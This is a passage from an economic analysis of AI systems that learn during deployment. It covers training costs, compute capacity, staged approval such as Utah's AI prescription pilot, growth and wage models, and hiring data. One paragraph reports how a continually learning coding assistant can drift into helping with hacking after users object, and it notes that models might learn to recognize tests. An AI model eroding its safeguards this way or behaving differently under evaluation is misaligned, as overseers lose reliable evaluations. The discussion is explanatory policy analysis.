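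The calculation assumes that all the copies do the same job and that everything they learn in one workplace applies in the next. Patel's main objection to today's AI is that so much of a job is specific to the company. If 20% of the training is specific to each workplace and the machine learns that part just as inefficiently, it costs $4 million to teach the general part once and another $1 million for each new workplace.

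| How the 1,000 workers are spread out | Training people | Training the machine |
|---|---|---|
| All at one employer | $50 million | $5 million |
| 100 at each of 10 employers | $50 million | $14 million |
| One at each of 1,000 employers | $50 million | $1,004 million |

So an AI that learns slowly could save a big insurer money but be too expensive for a small broker. With one worker per employer, the AI could break even only if less than 1% of its training were specific to that employer. A system that learned the trade slowly in central training but picked up each employer's rules quickly from its input would avoid this problem. Current models already do something similar with short games.

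If a person needs six months to learn the job and the machine needs 100 times as much experience, a single instance would take 50 years. A thousand instances could collect the same experience in about 18 days, as long as they saw different kinds of claim and the developer could merge what they learned. Without merging, the developer could still copy a trained instance cheaply, but only after the first one had finished learning.

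### How many copies the chips could run

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Probably 12 to 16 million were running, since new chips take months to install.

The number of workers they could support depends on how quickly they produce text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) worked this out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the total supply, running a Chinese model with a trillion weights. If each request contained 8,000 tokens of material to read, these chips could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, as in long agent sessions, they could write only 500 million. Epoch AI assumed that a user expects at least 35 tokens a second, which gives

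20 billion / 35 ≈ 570 million instances, or
500 million / 35 ≈ 14 million instances

The lower figure is the better guide to a learner that has to keep a job's history in view.

An instance running nonstop generates about 3 million tokens a day. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated, from METR's software tasks, that GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. On that basis, 14 million instances could do the work of roughly 5 to 54 million people, but only on tasks the model can do. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the technology blog 01.me, estimated about 6.8 million digital employees for the whole world in early 2026. These numbers are very rough. Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

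The company with the first learner would have only a share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other lab at the end of 2025, about a tenth of what was running, and about half of that went to serving customers. That half, a twentieth of the world's chips, could run about 1.8 million long-context instances, compared with 2.1 million staff at the largest human employer.

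Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. The figures for late 2026 could therefore be three to five times higher than those above. But Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for supply, and reported that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% in 2026. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion this year, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that its customers were still asking for more. Ordinary computer memory is also scarce. Alderson records that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

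A company with a working learner could get around some of this by outbidding others for computing capacity. Anthropic has already agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, a competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The leading labs were using less than half of all AI chips at the end of 2025, which left many for them to bid on. A very expensive learner would also become cheaper quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual decline, an instance that cost $1 million a year to run would cost about $16,000 a year three years later.

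These estimates assume that all the instances share one set of weights. Patel calculates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like the large Chinese model DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 answers at once. Giving one person a fully separate set of weights might take over 100 times as much computing power per answer. If each copy's weights changed separately as it learned, the same chips could support far fewer AI workers. Regularly merging the copies would therefore save money as well as spread knowledge.

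### Permission to work

Insurers start a new claims handler with a payout limit well below $200,000 and raise it as she proves reliable. They would probably extend a machine's authority in the same way.

In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

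If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be around 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without a serious error about one time in 20. After 500 cases without one, the rate could still be around 0.6%. That seems low enough for a doctor to stop checking prescriptions for acne cream, but a regulator would want many more cases before a doctor stopped checking chemotherapy.

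Staged approval suits a model that can be copied. A hospital has to supervise every new doctor separately, whereas 500 reviewed cases could count for every copy of the same model. But the copies also share their faults. A careless claims handler mishandles only her own claims, while a flaw in the model could affect a thousand handlers' worth of claims on the same day, so an insurer might sensibly require a longer trial for the model than for a person.

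An initial review is much less reliable for a model that keeps learning, because a later patient may see a different model from the one the doctor reviewed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it gradually learns to give in whenever somebody objects. Its original test results then no longer describe how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

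Suppose Nolla's system saw 100 patients a day and updated its weights every night. If each update restarted Utah's count, a doctor would have to approve every prescription indefinitely. But without any restarts, the approval would soon apply to a model that no longer existed. The Oxford group suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it exceeds those limits. Nobody yet has a mature way to measure that drift, and repeated testing could teach a model to recognize tests. Patel would replace the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections.

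Weekly batches would be easier to regulate than continuous updates, because each release stays the same long enough to be tested. They would also make it easier to decide who is liable. If a model has been learning from a clinic's patients for six months and then harms one, the cause could be the developer's training, the clinic's cases or both. With numbered releases and a log of what went into each, a court could at least examine those records. But testing delays releases, and developers will be reluctant to accept that, because a model that learns mostly from use falls further behind with each month it spends in testing. As Patel points out, labs would therefore be under pressure to release their best models earlier.

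### Work that needs hands, or time

Patel thinks a human-like learner would largely solve robotics. His evidence is that people can operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with them after very little training, so the machines are good enough but lack a mind that learns quickly. He seems right about the mind, but someone still has to build the robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 540,000 new industrial robots in 2024. At that rate, it would take more than 60 years to make one for every hundred workers in the world. Production would certainly increase if each robot became far more useful, but new factories first need land, permits, motors and construction crews.

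Some office work is slow for a different reason, which is that results take a long time to arrive. A claims lawyer finds out whether her strategy was good when the court rules, perhaps 18 months later. A thousand copies of an AI could follow a thousand cases at once and learn more from them than any lawyer could, but they would still have to wait 18 months for the rulings. Patel makes a similar point about building a business or winning an election, which nobody can replay thousands of times to find out which decision mattered.

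### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel argues that if firms aren't hiring AI in large numbers, it is because AI can't do the jobs. People who expect AI to transform the economy often attribute its modest effect so far to the slow spread of new technology, an explanation Patel calls "cope". He borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy almost immediately. Companies hire strangers all the time without redesigning themselves, and an AI that was truly like a person would be easier to take on because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Patel (2025) had already rejected the idea that stodgy managers were to blame.

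But slow adoption doesn't prove that a technology is lacking something. The best-known argument for this comes from the history of electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920. The motors worked, but factories had been laid out around one big steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The largest gains came only after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

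Surveys show that firms' use of AI is widespread but still shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives who were asked about their own use averaged an hour and a half a week. These results would be the same whether the tools couldn't do much or firms hadn't yet reorganized around them.

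Spending on coding agents is more revealing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, largely because of demand for coding and other agent work. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, about 700 million per employee. Even with lawyers and budget committees, large companies changed their habits within months once the models could do a valuable job. This supports Patel's argument, but programming is an unusually easy place to start because programmers can test code before using it, undo mistakes, and work without a license.

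Even the comparison with immigrants supports Patel less in licensed work. A surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of supervised training before she can practise alone, even if she is already excellent. Utah's doctor is checking acne prescriptions for much the same reason. In office jobs that need no license, a system that could learn like a person should spread far faster than electricity did, because it would fit into a job that already exists. In medicine, law and any work that moves large sums of money, it would have to meet other requirements besides ability.

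### What it could do to growth

When Patel asked whether broad deployment would set off an explosion, Sutskever said he thinks rapid economic growth is likely, because there would be a very efficient worker and strong pressure to use it. But he added that the world is enormous and its parts change at different speeds. He expects countries with friendlier rules to grow faster and calls the overall pace hard to predict.

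Epoch AI's case for explosive growth is that a shortage of workers limits the economy, and manufacturers can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. If AI could replace people completely, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now. The effect would be small at first, because the 5 to 54 million workers in the estimate above equal only 0.15% to 1.5% of the world workforce of about 3.6 billion. If AI capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it would match the human workforce in three and a half to five and a half years. Within a few years after that, each doubling of AI capacity would nearly double the total supply of labour.

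Investors might not be able to fund growth like that. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading labs will have no more chips to take over from others. After that, investors would have to more than double their spending every year to keep the labs' computing power growing fourfold a year. That is feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

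Economists who model less capable AI get much smaller numbers. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, with a median of 0.68. They use a formula from Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on by the average saving on each. Acemoglu himself estimated 4.6% of tasks and a saving of about 14%, which gives a total productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years.

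A human-level learner would change both inputs. If it took on 40% of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. That would roughly double a rich country's growth rate, a very large change but far from explosive growth. The formula leaves out any speed-up in scientific research and any growth in the number of AI workers after they have taken over the tasks. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on those two effects.

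## Hiring and the demand for human labour

Faster growth would not necessarily mean more work for people. Economists usually explain why with the task model of labour demand, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) and several related papers. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks. A claims handler, for example, reads the report, checks the policy, calls the garage and decides what to pay. The insurer gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever gets the same result more cheaply.

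### Old tasks and new ones

Automation lowers the demand for labour by moving tasks from people to machines. But it also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and firms need more of the tasks that people still do. The economy also keeps producing new tasks, and until now people have nearly always done them first. In the simplest version of the model, total pay is

W = s × Y

where s is the share of tasks that people do and Y is the value of output. If machines take over a tenth of people's tasks and output rises by 5%, total pay falls to 0.9 × 1.05 = 94.5% of its old level. If new tasks then replace six tenths of what people lost, s recovers to 96% of its starting value and total pay ends up slightly higher than before.

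The formula also shows why a machine that is slightly cheaper than a person can be worse for workers than one that is much cheaper. A machine that is only 2% cheaper still takes over the whole task, but it barely lowers the price, so customers don't buy much more of anything.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added 0.47%. For 1987 to 2017, their estimates are a 0.70% reduction from automation and a 0.35% gain from new tasks. Even so, David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

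A human-level learner would weaken new tasks as a source of jobs, because it could learn them too. Earlier machines were built for particular tasks. When spreadsheets took over the arithmetic in an accounts office, the office invented new kinds of analysis, which people had to do because the spreadsheet couldn't learn them. A human-level learner could start learning the new analysis at the same time as a person, and if it learned about as fast, the person would have no head start.

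How much new tasks add to the demand for human labour depends on how long people do them before machines take over. Suppose new tasks equal to 1% of all work appear every year. If people do each one for 30 years, about 30% of all work at any time consists of new tasks that people do. If they do each one for two years, the figure is 2%. The economy could therefore create new tasks at the same rate as before and still employ far fewer people in them.

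Many employment forecasts assume that people will fill the new jobs that technology creates, as they have in the past. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones. That forecast is reasonable for machines that cannot learn a new occupation by themselves, but if AI learns as well as people do, the new jobs might still appear and go to machines. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, also points to the jobs that past technological revolutions created, but adds that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

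### A ceiling on wages

If a machine can fully replace a person in some kind of work, its cost limits what the person can earn. Let c be the cost of running the machine for an hour, including any supervision it needs, and q its output relative to a person's. The most an employer would pay a person is then

w = c / q

If a machine costs $12 an hour and does 80% as much work per hour as a person, it does one person-hour of work for $12 / 0.8 = $15. An employer that pays a claims handler more than $15 an hour is spending more than the machine would cost for the same work. A claims handler who earns $30 an hour today has to take a pay cut of at least half or find work that the machine can't do.

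The wage ceiling falls as the machine learns. A new instance that does 0.4 of a person's work for $12 an hour sets the ceiling at $30, so the handler earning $30 is safe for now. When practice brings the machine up to 0.8, the ceiling is $15, and at 1.2 it is $10. Falling computing costs also lower the ceiling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold in a year. If the $12 fell that fast, the ceiling at 0.8 would drop from $15 to $3.75 in a year. No rich country would let wages fall that low, and in a country with a minimum wage of $10, employers would stop hiring people for the job.

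Pay could be well below the ceiling, because people who lose this kind of work compete for the jobs that are left. It could also stay at $30 for years in a firm that hasn't bought the machine. The ceiling applies only to work the machine can do from start to finish, and the outcome may be quite different if a person still has to do one of the tasks.

### When part of the job has to stay human

A machine that takes over four fifths of a job can make the person who does the remaining fifth more valuable. Suppose h is the share of the work, measured in time, that a person has to do, and machines do the rest k times as fast as a person would. If she has to wait for the machine before she can go on, output per worker rises by a factor of

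1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

With h at 0.2 and k at 10, the factor is about 3.6. It never exceeds 1 / 0.2 = 5, however fast the machine gets. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

If each worker produces five times as much, a firm needs more workers only if demand for its product grows more than fivefold. An insurer is unlikely to see that much growth, because people don't have more car accidents when claims become cheaper to process. A software company might, because many small firms that never considered having their own software would order some at a fifth of the old price.

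INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both the United States and France, while the industry's value added has been rising. That would happen if demand had grown more slowly than output per worker, but it could also reflect the end of a hiring boom.

The human part of a job can limit output even when the machine is very fast. Jack Clark of Anthropic told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the company's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years (speech printed in *Import AI 477*, Clark 2026). METR's central estimate is that the company makes AI progress only about twice as fast. If only coding had sped up, these figures would fit a job in which coding used to take about 55% of the time. This estimate is rough at best, because ten times as much code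 isn't ten times as much useful code, and research also has to wait for computing power.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a more detailed model of this kind. A project consists of E decisions, of which a share ν is novel, meaning that the AI agent can't guess what the person wants. The person has to settle those herself, and spends a further amount c per decision on checking and correcting the agent's work. Her total effort is

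H = (ν + c) × E

A better agent reduces ν and c, but a project twice as long still takes the worker twice as much effort. Liang also argues that organizations will want smaller teams as agents improve, because each person will produce more, which gives their colleagues more to coordinate.

Even a very good agent's work would need checking. Liang calculates that a 100-step project has only a 36.6% chance of succeeding if each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes. This is a strong argument that people will remain useful as long as agents make mistakes they can't catch themselves.

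The share of decisions that a person must settle stays constant only if the agent doesn't learn during the project. Liang states this assumption and considers continual learning the most likely way for the model to fail. Suppose the agent remembers each answer and applies it to similar decisions, so that the chance of needing the person falls to 1/t at the t-th decision. Over 1,000 decisions, she would settle about seven, compared with 200 if the share stayed at a fifth. If checking still takes 0.05 units of effort per decision, her total effort falls from 250 units to about 57, with 50 of them spent on checking.

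Experience should also reduce the amount of checking needed, as in Utah's acne pilot. The table shows how a shrinking human share of the work affects a firm when demand for its output triples, assuming that machines do their part in almost no time.

| Share of the job that must stay human | Maximum output per worker | Workers needed if demand triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 60% of the original number |
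| 10% | 10 times | 30% |
| 5% | 20 times | 15% |
| 1% | 100 times | 3% |

To keep its original headcount, the firm would need demand to grow fivefold in the first row and a hundredfold in the last. Few products could see demand grow a hundredfold, although computing has.

The bottleneck argument holds for jobs in which people will keep doing part of the work for a lasting reason, such as a law. It's much weaker where a person does that part only because she has learned something about the firm that the AI hasn't learned yet.

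### If machines could learn every job

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, which he divides into two kinds. Bottleneck work is whatever the economy can't grow without, such as producing energy or doing research. Supplementary work is everything else, such as live performance, and the amount of it could stay fixed without holding back growth. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work.

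In the long run, wages in this model converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. This is the wage ceiling applied to the whole economy. Labour's share of income goes to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If the world had 1,000 times the computing power needed to replace every worker, all human work together would add only about a thousandth to output, which explains the paper's title.

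Even if wages fell to a thousandth of all income, people could earn more than they do today if the economy grew large enough. Pay would depend on how much computing power a machine needs to do one person's job and how much that power could earn in other uses. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed and so lower wages. Whether wages rose or fell, most income would go to the owners of the computers, so people who lived on their wages would fall far behind people who owned shares.

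*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) focuses more on the transition than on its endpoint. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that simpler tasks are automated first. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, because people then always have valuable work. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

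Wages may rise for a time before then. As machines multiply, the tasks still left to people become more valuable, which pushes wages up. But people who lose other tasks to machines compete for the remaining work, which pushes wages down. Which effect is stronger depends on whether investment in machines and equipment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over five, which are also the two ends of Sutskever's range. Wages rise for some time before collapsing on the 20-year path, but collapse within a few years on the five-year path.

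A human-level learner fits their second case better than their first. People can do a task, however complex, only if they can learn it, and a machine that learns as well as a capable person could presumably learn it too. The first case requires people to keep an advantage at the most complex work, which they might do if the machine learned a little less well than the best people. Neither model accounts for government opposition or for firms that take 20 years to reorganize.

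### Reasons people might stay in demand

Some customers prefer to be served by a person. Computers have been better than people at chess for almost thirty years, and fans still watch people play it. Parents may prefer a human teacher for a small child even if a machine teaches reading faster. As machine-made goods become cheaper, households could spend more of their income on such services, which might then employ a large part of the population. Wages in these jobs are harder to predict. If most office workers lost their jobs and retrained as nursery teachers, for example, the extra supply could push down nursery teachers' pay. Tastes can also change, and a customer who insists on a human claims handler today may later accept a machine that pays within an hour.

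The law requires a person for other work, such as signing a prescription or signing off a bridge, and a court can punish the doctor or engineer who does it. Ramírez and colleagues found that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. They treat this as a barrier for displaced workers, but a machine can't easily get past it either. But legal responsibility probably protects fewer jobs than it seems to. If a machine prepares a file that used to take a lawyer two hours, and she needs five minutes to review and sign it, she can sign 24 files in the time she used to spend preparing one. Unless clients want far more legal work, the signing requirement would then protect only one in 24 of those lawyers' jobs.

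A shortage of chips could also protect people's jobs for a while. Nobody will sell an insurer an hour of computing for $12 if a drug company will pay $200 for it. At that price, the wage ceiling for claims handlers is 200 / 0.8 = $250 an hour, so it has no effect on a handler who earns $30. She keeps her job even though AI could do it, because the computing is worth more to the drug company. This protection is strongest just after the first AI that learns as well as people appears, and it weakens as more data centers are built.

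Governments can also create demand for human labour. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A government could decide to give these jobs to people regardless of what machines cost.

### What has happened to hiring so far

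The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and compared what happened to each group after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

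Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed occupations it grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of AI destroying jobs across the economy.

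The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. It is largest in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them. The researchers identified these occupations from a classification of real requests to Anthropic's Claude. Where people mostly use AI to help them work, employment was flat or rising. Base pay hardly changed.

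Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, but some of their evidence suggests that AI contributed. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Higher interest rates alone wouldn't explain why the gap depends on age and on whether people use AI to automate the work. But the gap shrinks when they adjust for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the difference between occupations began before generative AI. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations were already falling in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

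The result also depends on the choice of firms, because the sample leans toward large firms and includes only those that survived the whole period. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. It adds that the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. AI probably explains part of the 19%, but nobody knows how much.

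New graduates seem to have had a similar experience. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, and their earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries. This is compatible with the stable base pay in the ADP data, because a junior analyst's salary may stay the same while fewer graduates become junior analysts.

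The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US took a much broader measure in November 2026. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Like the Stanford researchers, they found that firms had never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. Irwin and Brown report that the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the broader economy.

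The size of the shortfall depends on which trend one extends. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 in finance, information, and professional and business services, and gets a shortfall of about 3 million. Both figures show that white-collar hiring has slowed a lot, but they don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree, as the Burning Glass report acknowledges.

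Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared more than 1,500 occupations in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, using administrative records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026. They had a language model rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main numbers for workers aged 21 to 29, measured from November 2022.

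| Permanent jobs, ages 21 to 29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Change in departures | −23% | −6% |

The difference in hires is about 75,000 permanent jobs a year. It is much smaller among older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

The fall in departures makes the fall in hiring less alarming, because firms have fewer posts to refill when fewer people leave. If an occupation used to have 1,000 hires and 900 departures a year, these changes would bring it to 720 hires and 693 departures, so it would still grow, but by 27 jobs a year instead of 100. Firms that use AI intensively also don't differ significantly from others in total employment. But a job market in which few people change jobs is hard on people who don't have a job yet.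 The study links the slowdown to exposed occupations more firmly than to AI itself, since young people might also be staying in their jobs because they see few vacancies elsewhere.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Young people's hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects the whole market. This is compatible with the French and American results, which also rely on a comparison with less exposed jobs, but it is a reason not to blame AI for the entire fall in any country. DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made for other reasons.

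None of these studies is good evidence about a human-level learner, because the AI they cover mostly doesn't learn on the job. That limitation probably affects which workers lose work, as well as how many. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as what is in textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Current models are trained on textbooks but lack what a person learns from ten years at a claims desk, so workers with that experience become more useful.

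An AI that learns as well as people could acquire that experience, so the workers who have been safest since 2022 might be exposed too. Extending the 19% gap wouldn't predict this. The AI might also start in the junior posts that have been shrinking, since it would need beginners' tasks to practise on. The studies cover years in which models improved enormously, so they average the effects of ChatGPT in 2023 with those of agents in 2026.

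### Hire now, wait or use agents

Employers can change their plans before AI that learns as well as people exists. Training a person takes years to pay off, and the sooner a machine might take over the job, the fewer years the employer has to recover the cost.

Suppose the insurer spends $50,000 to train a claims handler, who is then worth $20,000 a year more to the firm than she costs. The firm recovers its money after two and a half years. If it hires her in December 2026, it makes a profit as long as no machine takes over the job before mid-2029. Under the earlier illustration of Sutskever's range, the chance that a human-level learner arrives by then is about 3%. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, there is a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. A manager who believes the first forecast should hire her without hesitation, while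 one who believes the second should first consider whether the firm will recover the training cost.

The second manager may do better by waiting even if hiring would be profitable on average. Economists call this the option value of delay. It arises when a firm can't recover the money it spends and will know more later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out the general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

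Say the insurer needs the post for six years unless a learner takes over, and will find out after one year whether that happens. If no learner comes, hiring now brings in six years of surplus, or $120,000, for a net gain of $70,000. If one does come, the firm collects $20,000 and has spent $50,000, so it loses $30,000. By waiting a year, the firm avoids that loss, but it gives up a year of surplus in the case where no learner comes and gains only $50,000. Let p be the chance that the learner takes over after a year. Hiring now is better if

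(1 − p) × $20,000 > p × $30,000

which means p has to be below 40%. Hiring doesn't become unprofitable on average until p reaches 70%. Between the two, the firm turns down a hire that it expects to make money on, because it expects to make more by waiting.

Today's agents make it cheaper for a firm to delay hiring. An agent that can handle only the simplest claims might be worth $8,000 to the firm in the year the post is empty. This is much less than a trained person is worth, but the firm can cancel the subscription at any time.

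| Chance that a learner takes over after a year | Hire now | Wait a year | Wait a year and use agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0% | $70,000 | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| 30% | $40,000 | $35,000 | $43,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| 70% | $0 | $15,000 | $23,000 |

With the agent, the firm should wait once p is above 24%, instead of 40%. So even a fairly poor agent can lead the firm not to hire a person for a job the agent can't do, because the agent can fill in until the firm knows more. The relevant chance is that a learner will be cheap enough, permitted and doing this particular job in a year's time, which is much less likely than one existing in a laboratory.

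The example leaves out the cost of dismissing someone, which would make waiting more attractive. In France, where permanent employees are expensive to dismiss, a firm that was unsure about AI would cut permanent hires first and might use temporary contracts instead. The French figures, which count permanent hires, are at least consistent with this. Competition for staff makes waiting less attractive. If most insurers wait and AI that learns as well as people doesn't arrive, they will all want experienced handlers at the same time, and a firm that trained its own will be better off.

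It's unclear how many employers reason this way. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais, firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. But in a euro-area survey analysed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Neither survey shows whether any firm has left a post empty because it expects better AI. If firms were doing so, the payroll data would show fewer hires, few extra layoffs and the largest effect on the young, much as they do now. Some of the 19% gap could therefore be a response to what employers expect AI to do rather than to what it has already done.

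Employers have no reason to delay hiring for work that is quick to learn. If training costs $15,000 and the first year brings in $20,000, the firm comes out ahead even if a machine takes over after one year. Employers have the most reason to delay hiring for jobs that require long and expensive training, so a forecast that machines will take over could by itself reduce the number of people who learn those jobs.

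## Training people when machines can learn the same job

Employers pay for only part of the training their staff receive, and how much they pay depends on who else can use the skills. Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) separates general skills, useful to many employers, from firm-specific skills, useful only to the present one. A claims handler who learns insurance law can use it at any insurer, but what she learns about her own firm's software is of no use once she leaves.

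When firms compete for workers, a firm that teaches a general skill gets nothing back, because it then has to pay the employee as much as its rivals would. Becker concluded that trainees pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn:

W = M − k

The trainee's wage (W) equals the value of what she produces during training (M) minus what the firm spends on teaching her (k). If she produces $45,000 of work in her first year and the teaching costs $15,000, she earns $30,000.

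Firm-specific training is riskier for both sides, because the employer loses what it spent if the employee quits, and the employee loses what she spent if the firm lays her off. Becker expected them to split the cost, and firms to pay trained staff more than they could earn elsewhere so that they would stay. The American armed forces, by contrast, paid to train pilots and then offered them less than civilian employers did. At the time, well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

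Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explain in *Beyond Becker* (1999) why firms do pay for some general training. Changing jobs is difficult and other employers can't easily tell how good a worker is, so training often raises her pay by less than it raises her output. If training adds $10,000 a year to her output and only $6,000 to the best offer she could get elsewhere, her employer keeps $4,000 a year and may find the training worth paying for.

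If a machine learns the job, whoever paid for the skill bears the loss. For general skills that is mostly the employee, who may have accepted years of low pay to learn one occupation and can't spread the risk as a large firm can.

### Routine work as tuition

Few trainees could afford to pay an expert for several years of teaching, so they work in exchange for it. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. It pays her much less, and the difference covers the time partners spend teaching her. AI can now do much of the contract review. The economist Luis Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

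AI also makes a well-trained associate more productive, which gives the firm a reason to keep training people. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the race between these effects. What matters is the ratio of two outputs:

X / a > e ≈ 2.718

X is the output of a fully trained person, and a is the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. When X/a is above e (about 2.72), an apprenticeship is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

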